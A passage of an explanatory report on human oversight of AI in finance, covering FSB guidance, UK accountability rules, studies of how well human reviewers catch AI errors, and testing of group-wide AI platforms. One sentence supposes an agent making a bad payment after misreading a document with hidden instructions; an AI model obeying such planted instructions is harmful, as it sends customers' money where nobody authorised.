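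Monitoring covers the time between samples. The FSB's draft recommends monitoring agents' actions as well as their outputs, for example by checking whether an agent queries databases that its task doesn't require.

The last element is a tested way to stop the system. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, when a faulty software installation flooded the market with unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff trying to fix the fault made it worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working properly. A firm that has rehearsed a shutdown is less likely to improvise like that. The FSB's draft also allows for a gradual return from autonomous to human operation. This requires people who can still do the work by hand, and the final FSB report, as DIGIT summarises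 it, lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI.

### Who answers under British rules

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the most developed attempt to make someone responsible for all these controls. It began with banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other licensed firms, although lawmakers left payment firms out. Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager if it can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Below that level, firms must certify each year that people in certain risky jobs are fit to do them. One of those jobs is approving and monitoring trading algorithms, so the regime already covers a business in which no person reviews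 each decision.

The PRA's fine on Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, shows how the regime applies to technology. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built and run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised this supplier adequately. He had not written the software or approved the failed transactions, but he had accepted assurances about the platform's readiness without enough checking. An executive could make the same mistake with an AI system.

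There is no separate post for AI, and most respondents opposed creating a specific responsibility for it when the Bank and the FCA consulted on the idea. The chief operating officer usually answers for technology, the chief risk officer for the control framework and the head of lending for loans. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the FSB's consultation, objects to this sort of division, arguing that model risk, cyber, data and conduct teams each see one component and that nobody is accountable for the authority the firm has delegated to the system as a whole. The point is sound, although a vendor may gain from a new category of assurance. If an agent makes a bad payment because it misread a document containing hidden instructions, three executives can each plausibly say the failure was in someone else's area. A firm can deal with this by naming one senior manager to answer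 for each important system.

British regulators have chosen to explain their existing rules rather than change them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they agree on not proposing AI-specific rules for finance. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. The Mills Review took the same approach. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers Regime will stay unchanged, and the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

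The FCA has since published some guidance. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and testing programmes. The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers. Such limits are a system-level control, but a consumer who must approve a purchase before the agent makes it is also reviewing an individual decision.

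### Six forms of oversight in the FSB's guidance

The FSB tries to fit both approaches into one sound practice on human oversight. In the final version of October 2026, as DIGIT paraphrases it, firms should maintain effective human supervision in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each AI application. The June draft spelled out the forms that such supervision can take:

| Form | What people do | Example in the June draft |
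|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer is frustrated |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy to allow, set guardrails and manage the overall impact | Overseeing AI agents |
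| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | Reconsidering a loan refusal |

A firm can combine these forms. An insurer might put a person in the loop for rejected health claims and on the loop for routine travel claims, and offer an appeal for both. The draft also recommends triggers for switching between forms, so that a system returns to closer supervision if its error rate rises. The staff who monitor a system after deployment should be different from those who designed it.

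For agents, the draft makes human review of individual cases one part of controlling the whole system. Firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. Payments above a certain value, for example, may need approval from one or two people. Where machines do most of the monitoring, the firm and the individuals in charge remain ultimately accountable. Firms should also study how reviewers behave. Reviewers who approve everything without changes may be rubber-stamping, while constant overrides may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

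The final text moved somewhat towards case review, with approval triggers for agents and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. The Express Tribune reports that the FSB made the change in response to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks that agents pose. The change is consistent with the officials' remarks in May, since a firm can hold an executive accountable for the whole system and still require approval for its riskiest actions.

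So the FSB reconciles the two approaches quite well in design, but it does less to settle the choice between them, because each firm sets its own thresholds. One bank could require approval for agent payments above €500 and another only above €50,000, and both could claim to be acting in proportion to risk. The practices are also voluntary.

Large firms want to keep that freedom. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, asks regulators in its response not to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). JPMorganChase likewise supports practices that focus on outcomes and are proportionate to the use of AI. These firms benefit from flexibility, but a fixed threshold would still be hard to defend across businesses as different as card payments and corporate lending.

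In contrast, Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, argues that the practice neglects customers because the FSB treats oversight as an internal control and leaves out what happens when an agent's action affects their payment rights. This is only partly fair, since the draft lists contestability among its six forms. But its example is a refused loan, and it offers much less to a customer whose money an agent has already sent to the wrong account.

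The draft's advice on models that firms can't fully explain contains another tension. It lists more human oversight as one way to compensate, but the firm would then rely on review most heavily where review is hardest. The FSB also lists more testing and narrower permitted uses, which look like better ways to compensate. If such controls aren't enough, the FSB would have the firm consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse.

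### Decisions that a later check cannot repair

Supporters of system-level control and supporters of case review agree that a person should approve some decisions beforehand, but not every card payment. They disagree about the many decisions in between, and the amount of money involved is a poor guide to which of those need a person's review. A bank can reverse a wrongful credit card refusal within a week, with little harm to anyone. A family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house because the seller has sold it to someone else by the time their appeal succeeds. An account freeze over suspected fraud may involve only €900, but if that money is for rent, the customer needs a person to review the freeze that day.

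It also matters whether anyone would notice the mistake. When a bank wrongly approves a loan, the borrower defaults and the error shows up in the monitoring. An applicant who is wrongly refused has no repayment record, so the comparison of predicted with actual defaults covers only the people the bank accepted. The nurse and the cancer patient could be refused for years while the model's figures looked excellent.

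This makes after-the-fact control much safer for approvals than for refusals. A lender could automate most approvals within a limit on total exposure and have officers read all the refusals, or a large sample of them. It could also lend to a small random group of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Some will default, which costs the lender money, but the experiment produces evidence that no reviewer can supply.

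The FSB's June draft uses health insurance claims to illustrate approval beforehand and loan refusals to illustrate appeal afterwards. These examples don't settle which decisions need approval and which need only a right of appeal. Many people would agree that health insurance claims need the stricter check, but someone who has just lost a house over a refused mortgage might not, and the AI Act puts credit scoring and health insurance pricing in the same high-risk category.

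### Whether an executive can answer for a decision nobody saw

Executives already answer for decisions they don't see. A bank's head of retail lending doesn't read every file that 500 loan officers handle. Under the British regime, executives need only take reasonable steps, such as choosing competent people, setting limits, and watching for warning signs and acting on them. An executive can do much the same for a model. In some respects it's easier, because a bank can test a model on 10,000 cases before using it, which it can't do with a new loan officer.

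The comparison does not hold below the level of the executive, because each of the 500 officers is also responsible for their own decisions and can refuse an order, report a colleague or remember why a case went the way it did. British conduct rules apply personally to most of a bank's staff. If software replaces all 500 officers, only the executive remains responsible. A single model also makes the same mistake everywhere, whereas the officers would have made different ones.

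Under the standard of reasonable steps, no individual is to blame if the executive did everything properly and the system still wrongly refused 200 people a month. The firm remains liable and can compensate those it identifies, which may be enough for a supervisor concerned with safety and fair outcomes. Someone who believes that a person should take responsibility for each refusal will find this inadequate.

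However, adding a reviewer may not improve matters. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An officer who must clear 400 recommendations in a morning is in that position. The officer's name is on each decision, but the people who set the workload and chose the model had more influence over the outcome. Certavixx describes how a firm can reach this point gradually, as oversight that still formally exists turns into routine approval. It would then be fairer, and probably more effective, to hold the executive responsible for the officer's workload as well as for the model.

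Answering for a decision can also mean explaining it, which fining an executive doesn't do. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that produced the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. The FSB's draft calls on firms to record an agent's intermediate steps, including its reasoning for each decision it makes by itself. An employee who never saw the original decision may be able to use good records to reconstruct and correct it. Without such records, neither the executive nor a reviewer who approved the decision months ago among 400 others is likely to be able to tell the customer what went wrong.

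## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A human reviewer is supposed to stop an AI system's wrong decisions before they take effect, and most firms rely on this check. Firms in Luxembourg, for example, reported a human in the loop for 90% of the AI uses they described. The protection this gives depends on how many of the system's errors reviewers correct and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly change.

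### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a machine's output despite information that contradicts it. Suppose a model recommends refusing a florist a loan because sales fell in January. The officer refuses the loan even though three years of accounts on the screen show the same dip every January. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this an error of commission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The guarantees missing from the Ohio bank's summaries are an example, and they are hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

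Unwarranted override is the opposite mistake, in which the reviewer rejects a correct output. Some reviewers trust their own experience too much, and some may want to show that the job still needs them.

Attention also fades when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a good credit model also see few errors. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a similar problem in recruitment, called "falling asleep at the wheel", where experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. A heavy workload adds to the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in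 *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found people especially likely to skip their own checks under mental strain.

Estimates of automation bias depend a lot on who takes part. Of the experiments reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Experts doing a realistic version of their own job showed much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for banks, although a loan officer with a heavy caseload also has reason to hurry.

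AI errors can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved them from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side 38 times (about 7% of assessments) and from wrong to right 29 times. The 7% rate must be higher among assessments where the AI was wrong, which is the figure that matters to a bank. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

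### When review adds errors

Suppose a system errs at rate e. Reviewers correct a share c of its errors and wrongly reverse a share f of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors that got past the reviewers, and the second covers the errors they introduced.

In an illustrative case, a system makes 10,000 decisions with e = 3%, c = 40% and f = 1%, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each file. The system makes 300 errors, of which reviewers correct 120 and leave 180. They also reverse 97 of the 9,700 correct decisions, so errors fall only from 300 to 277. The firm pays for about 1,670 hours of review, or some 72 hours for each error avoided.

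Review reduces errors only when e·c exceeds (1 − e)·f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. If e is 3% and c is 40%, f must be below about 1.2%.

| Illustrative case, 10,000 decisions | e | c | f | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3% | 40% | 1% | 300 | 277 |
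| Reviewers catch twice as many errors | 3% | 80% | 1% | 300 | 157 |
| Reviewers make fewer wrong reversals | 3% | 40% | 0.1% | 300 | 190 |
| Better system, same reviewers | 1% | 40% | 1% | 100 | 159 |

In the last row, a bank improves its model and keeps the same conscientious officers, but their review now adds 59 errors. In practice c would probably fall as well, because the officers would see fewer errors and become less alert.

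A bank can improve on this result by choosing which files people review. For example, 1,500 of the 10,000 files might be unclear cases that contain 180 of the 300 errors. If officers review only those files, with the same c and f, they correct 72 errors and introduce about 13, which leaves 241. That is fewer than if they reviewed every file, and it takes 15% of the work. This approach misses errors in files where the model's confidence is high, so the bank still needs some random checks.

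The formula also gives every error the same weight. If a corrected error saves €5,000 on average and a wrong reversal costs €1,000, the starting case looks much better, because reviewers save €600,000 and lose €97,000. A firm that defends its reviewers this way should be able to show which errors they catch.

### Loan officers with the final say

Lending offers some of the best field evidence because repayments eventually show, in part, whether a decision was right. This evidence is unfavorable to unaided people. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams describe a large US car lender that launched automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. They found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse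 on the risky and complex ones, which a bank would normally send to a person.

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer may still improve on it. In an early test from 2020, Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 firms that used a machine-generated credit score when extending trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. Half of the firms received extra discretion to depart from the machine's recommendations, and their credit risk fell more on average than that of the other half.

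A more detailed study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 at a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. The lender let an AI model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender assigns each application at random to an officer, who spends about half an hour online with the applicant and then decides.

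The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. But the officers' changes reduced the profit in about 43% of cases. The officers also approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, at lower interest rates, so part of the gain probably came from lending more.

In the study, officers added more value when their notes contained information the model lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a promise of support from the borrower's family. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town or had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to mental fatigue. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". Chen and colleagues treat asking borrowers for data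 the model had already processed as a sign of this attitude, and officers who did so tended to add less.

These estimates make the strong assumption that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under the model's terms. The data also exclude refused applications, so the results omit any good borrower whom the model approved but an officer turned away. The lender told the researchers that this was rare.

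Experiments with microloans suggest that reviewers' ability to catch AI errors depends heavily on what they can see. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian lender and varied how much evaluators knew about applicants and whether they saw the machine's explanation. Evaluators improved on the machine only when they had both rich information and explanations, and their decisions then led to significantly fewer defaults than the machine's alone. They linked new details to facts they had overlooked, some of which exposed the machine's mistakes.

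In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu summarizes a related experiment in which evaluators decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided again. Their final decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone. Explanations reduced this benefit when evaluators had little information about the applicant, perhaps because they had nothing to check the explanation against. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says the gains came from a small set of cases in which evaluators noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's reasoning. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse, as the formula would predict for an already accurate system.

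Human review may also be useful when it catches no errors. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found that giving a banker at a large European savings bank the final say over AI investment advice didn't lower the quality of the advice, and that customers were more likely to follow it. But customers who trust advice more because a person reviewed it are worse off if the reviewer misses bad advice.

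### Bankers and recruiters who overruled a fair system

Profit is a poor test of whether reviewers prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers' effect on discrimination directly in 2023, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

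The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. To imitate borrowing, each applicant received a small sum that tripled when invested, and chose how much to pay back. To imitate work, they added up numbers for five minutes. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their choices had performed. About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had.

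The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without AI they had favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. People overseeing the biased generic model therefore took on some of its bias, even though the researchers had warned them about it. The fair model did not remove bias over nationality.

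However, the reviewers often did not follow the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. The same reviewers can evidently reject a lot of good advice and still be influenced by some bad advice.

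The stakes were only a few euros, and a game about repaying a windfall leaves out most of what a loan officer knows, so officers at a real bank would often have better grounds for overruling a model. But the participants were professionals, and more than half often used decision support systems at work.

### Reviewing what a language model wrote

Debt collection provides a good recent test of how people review a language model's output. When a debtor in California doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check the paperwork against more than a dozen requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that gives a recommendation on whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on. They gave 66 law students 80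 minutes of training and 12 cases each, and gave only some of them the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They did best when they had to search many pages for a fact. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on whether the creditor had proved the balance owed. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some on questions that unaided students answered correctly. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

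The quotations probably helped, because a student could check one in seconds, but Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without them. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, compared with about four for the court's own attorneys. Hurried reviewers also miss errors that don't come from AI. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

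*EduPanel* (2026) is further from finance but measured catch rates directly. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers at a bank had these rates and acted on every objection, review would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

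The experts rarely revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI. In the formula, c counts only the errors that reviewers correct, so an officer who doubts a summary but approves the loan anyway does not add to it.

### Ben Green's objection and the proposed remedies

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often fail. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, based on a survey of 41 policies. People mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, but the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When a system harms someone, the agency and its vendor can blame the reviewer.

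Green would require institutions to justify the algorithm before they use it, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm.

Green was writing about governments. A bank has more reason than a government to find errors because it loses money on bad loans, but it loses much less when it wrongly refuses someone, and may never notice. Green's argument therefore applies most strongly to banks where customers are most exposed. Public approval of each system is hard to imagine for a private lender, but the demand for evidence can easily apply to banks too.

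The usual reply is that firms can make reviewers better. The evidence for this varies by remedy.

Researchers have tested displays the most. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the microloan experiments, the effect also depended on what else the reviewer knew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took a little extra work. Prompts to think harder are less dependable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people missed fewer errors with a prompt about assumptions than with a what-if prompt, but neither differed significantly from no prompt.

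In experiments, asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still showed some over-reliance.

Evidence on the effect of training is limited. In a 2008 laboratory study with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees experience a decision aid's failures. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The law students all received the same training, so their results can't show what effect it had.

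**Seeded cases** are files with known errors that a firm mixes into the normal work. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that, in a laboratory visual search task, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets. The gain may not be the same for loan files.

The Chinese lender's results at peak hours and the medical experts' larger errors under time pressure both support limiting reviewers' workloads, though neither study tested a limit. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green also cites tight schedules and large caseloads as reasons oversight fails.

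Pay also affects how people review AI decisions. In July 2024 a Chinese lender began to judge loan officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers then made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and conflicts of interest did less damage, but fatigue and aversion to the algorithm did more. Pay can also discourage people from examining the reasons for an AI's predictions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. Those who saw that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to overrule it. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations.

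### How a firm can test its own reviewers

A bank cannot learn from these studies how often its own officers catch errors. To estimate c, it can plant errors of the kind it fears in some of its files. The Ohio bank could delete a guarantee from 50 summaries and count how many officers notice and act. It must remove these files before any decision takes effect. If officers correct 20 of the 50, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. With 80 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. The bank should also vary the size of the planted errors and keep them rare. If one file in ten contains a planted error but only one in a hundred contains a real one, officers will be more alert than usual and the estimate will be too high.

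Estimating f, the rate at which officers reverse correct decisions, is harder because wrong reversals are rarer. The bank needs files on which it already knows the system was right. If officers reversed 10 out of 1,000 such files, the estimate would be 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. That interval includes 1.2%, which is about where review stops helping in the illustrative starting case, so even this test wouldn't settle whether the officers' review helps. A large bank could collect enough files within a few months, but a small one might need years.

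Someone also has to decide what the right answer was. Worledge and colleagues had three trained assistants assess each case independently and took the majority view. Even with written guidelines, pairs of assessors agreed only 88% of the time on one requirement. The right answer is even harder to determine when the question is fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a reviewer protecting applicants' rights may have to depart from the provider's statistical measure of fairness, so an override that looks unwarranted may be correct.

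Real overrides are easier to study, but repayments show only whether an officer was right to approve someone the model would have refused. When an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, the bank can have a second officer read a sample of the files without knowing what the model or the first officer decided. It should do the same for a sample of cases where the first officer agreed with the model, or it will not find the errors that both made.

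Override rates and reading times help identify problems in human review, but they do not measure accuracy. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a 60-page file has not read it, and a drop in overrides every afternoon suggests fatigue.

The most direct test is to let the model alone decide a small random share of cases and compare them with the reviewed ones. This measures the net effect of review, including any harm from delay, without separate estimates of c and f. The American car lender similarly used random assignment to compare people with a machine. A bank would want to limit the test to decisions it can easily reverse, and it would still need to give the files of refused applicants in both groups a second reading.

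## Building AI once for the group while each entity stays responsible

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes statisticians and spare staff, and a small bank rarely has either. In many groups, as in Luxembourg, the parent or a service company employs the people who could do this work. Groups therefore tend to build an AI system once and offer it to every subsidiary. Central specialists then control the system, while each subsidiary's board remains responsible for its effects on that subsidiary's customers.

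### How a group platform works

Suppose the Dutch parent also owns a small bank in Portugal. A central team in Amsterdam tests language models and credit models for accuracy, security and cost, and lists those that pass in a catalogue with their approved uses and known weaknesses. A developer in Lisbon who wants to summarise loan files picks a model from the catalogue and doesn't need a separate contract with a vendor.

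The developer's program reaches the model only through a gateway, a single access point that all the group's applications share. The gateway checks which application is calling and whether it has approval for that use, and it may remove customers' names. It then passes the request to the model and logs the request, the model's version and the answer. If a model is faulty, the team can withdraw it from the whole group by changing one setting. These controls work only if staff can't bypass the gateway. The FSB describes firms that restrict staff to specified tools on prescribed platforms.

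Before the gateway accepts a new application, someone has to approve the use case. The Lisbon unit describes the purpose, the data and the people affected, and rates the risk. A tool that searches the staff handbook might get approval within days, while one that affects lending would go through a full review and a pilot.

Every approved use then goes into an inventory. The FSB reports that some large international banks keep theirs on dedicated software that tracks approvals and shows which models depend on each other. Some banks that use less AI keep theirs in spreadsheets. For AI agents, banks also record which tools each agent can access. Some banks "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries, so that other units can reuse it without starting the review again.

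The team delivers each model with a dashboard that shows how often people use it, how often they overrule it and how often it is wrong. A subsidiary can see its own figures only if the gateway records which legal entity made each request. If the logs identify only the application, nobody can separate the Portuguese cases from the Dutch ones.

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, has a platform of this kind, which its Indian business also uses. DBS says its enterprise AI gateway, its knowledge repository and its data platform, called ADA, have helped it move from isolated projects to repeatable ones. *DBS's approach to AI at scale*, published by Frontier Enterprise, explains that ADA is the single source for data governance, quality and security, while a system called ALAN provides a standard procedure for deploying models. The group runs more than 2,000 models in over 430 use cases.

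Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that operates mainly in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, has a global inventory of live and planned AI uses. Teams consult it to find components they can reuse and to track approvals, according to The Asian Banker's *Standard Chartered positions AI Factory and SC GPT as enterprise reuse engines*. The bank told the magazine that it balances a central platform with "federated autonomy" through standardisation and transparency. Transparency helps a subsidiary learn what the platform does, but the subsidiary needs other rights to refuse to use it.

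### The case for building once

Specialists are scarce, and a group gets more out of them if they solve each problem once. Bahadir Yilmaz, chief analytics officer of the Dutch bank ING, told S&P Global (2025) that the bank had chosen a few uses "to learn quickly and scale effectively". One of them is a generative AI chatbot across seven countries. If each country had built its own, each team would have had to discover the same faults.

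Testing a language model centrally can save a group many hours. If a thorough test takes 600 hours, 15 subsidiaries that each run their own will spend 9,000 hours in total. One central test and a 70-hour local check in each subsidiary would take 1,650 hours.

Central control also makes standards more uniform. The FSB describes a large international bank that let AI spread through its business lines for a couple of years, ran into the limits of decentralised development, and then created a central AI group reporting to the chief executive. That group now sets priorities and applies the same risk, security and compliance standards everywhere. The FSB doesn't name the bank or give data on whether errors fell, so the case is better evidence of why groups centralise than of how well centralising works.

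A single inventory shows the parent when several subsidiaries depend on the same vendor and helps it negotiate with that vendor. The recitals to DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) note that financial firms often struggle to negotiate suitable terms with technology suppliers, or even to enforce audit rights they already have. A vendor that sends a bank with 200 employees its standard contract may be willing to negotiate with a group of 50,000. The subsidiary benefits if the contract gives it rights of its own, such as direct notice of updates.

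Without the platform, the Portuguese bank would probably buy a product it couldn't test properly, or its staff would use public chatbots. Comparing the platform with an ideal local system would be unfair, because a small subsidiary could never afford one.

### The case for local control

The subsidiary's board is responsible to its own supervisor, and approval from Amsterdam is not a defence. The directors can't exercise that responsibility if they can't test, delay or switch off a system.

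Local customers also differ in ways that a central team may not think of. Employees in Portugal are usually entitled to 14 monthly salaries a year, while Dutch employees normally get 12 and a holiday allowance of at least 8%. If the group's credit model estimates annual income by multiplying a monthly payslip by 12, the estimate will be about 7% too low for a typical Dutch employee, which the central team may accept as close enough, and 14% too low for a Portuguese one. Consumer law, credit registers and document languages differ as well.

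The group's interests can conflict with a subsidiary's even if everyone means well. After an outage, engineers will probably restore the bank with 900,000 customers before the one with 20,000. To justify the platform's cost, the parent may also want every subsidiary to use it, including those that a cheaper outside product would suit better.

A shared system also spreads faults, because a bad update reaches every subsidiary on the same day, whereas fifteen separate models would each have their own errors.

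TSB's failed move to its sister company's platform shows that common ownership may do little to protect a bank. The Spanish bank Sabadell owned both companies, but British regulators found that TSB had not managed the risks of the arrangement properly and fined TSB itself £48.65 million in 2022.

### An average that hides 1,800 errors

Now suppose the income model serves a million customers across the group, and count an estimate as an error if it is more than 10% off. The central team's dashboard might rest on these figures:

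| | Customers | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese subsidiary | 20,000 | 9% | 1,800 |
| Rest of the group | 980,000 | 2% | 19,600 |
| Whole group | 1,000,000 | 2.14% | 21,400 |

The model is wrong four and a half times as often in Portugal as elsewhere, so 1,400 more customers there get a bad estimate than if the model had the 2% error rate it has elsewhere. The team sees only the group-wide error rate of 2.14%, which gives it no reason to worry.

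The group-wide rate is g + w(s − g), where g is the error rate elsewhere, s is the subsidiary's error rate and w is the subsidiary's share of customers. Here w is 0.02, so a subsidiary error rate seven percentage points above the rate elsewhere adds only 0.14 points to the group-wide rate. If the dashboard raises an alarm at 3%, the Portuguese rate would have to reach 52% to trigger it. Even if the model were wrong about every customer in Portugal, the group-wide rate would be 3.96%.

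Random checks at group level don't help much. A sample of 1,000 customers would include about 20 from Portugal, and there is a 15% chance (0.91^20) that the model would be right about all 20.

The average can also improve after a harmful update. Suppose a new version raises the error rate in Portugal from 9% to 13% and cuts it elsewhere from 2% to 1.9%. That adds 800 errors in Portugal and removes 980 elsewhere, so the group-wide rate improves slightly and the central team meets its target.

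### What a local test has to cover

The subsidiary needs an error rate calculated from only its own customers. A fairly small sample is enough to detect a gap this wide. In 200 randomly chosen files, the Portuguese bank should find about four errors if the true rate is 2% and about 18 if it is 9%. If the bank investigates whenever it finds nine or more, it will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time and miss a 9% error rate less than 1% of the time.

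The local rate is also an average, so the bank must break it down by group. Perhaps 18,000 of its customers let the model read their bank accounts, which show all 14 payments, and the model makes errors on 2% of them. The other 2,000 sent a payslip, and their error rate is 72% rather than 100% because some employers spread the extra salaries over the year. That makes 360 + 1,440 = 1,800 errors among 20,000 customers, or 9%. A bank that knows only the 9% figure might ask for a new model, when it could instead ask customers for bank statements until Amsterdam corrects the calculation.

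To find such groups, testers need to know where Portugal differs. They should deliberately include local document types, local sources of credit data, customers with seasonal or foreign income, and anyone national law specifically protects. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 payslip customers and might miss smaller groups.

Income estimates that are too low lead to wrongful refusals, so the bank has to compare the estimates with documents rather than just wait for defaults. It also needs to test the model together with the staff who use it, because Portuguese loan officers who know about the 14 salaries may correct many of the errors before they do harm.

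The bank should judge the results against its own size. If each extra error costs €2,000, 1,400 of them cost €2.8 million. That loss would barely affect the group, but a subsidiary that earns €6 million a year would lose almost half its profit.

All of this has to happen before the model goes live in Portugal and again after any update that could change its results, because earlier findings apply only to the version that was assessed.

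### How EU law treats a sister company

In principle, DORA applies the same rules to technology from a sister company as to technology from an outside supplier. Its recitals state that services within a group "should not be automatically considered less risky". A firm that has more control over a sister company can take that into account in its risk assessment, but it has to show that the control exists.

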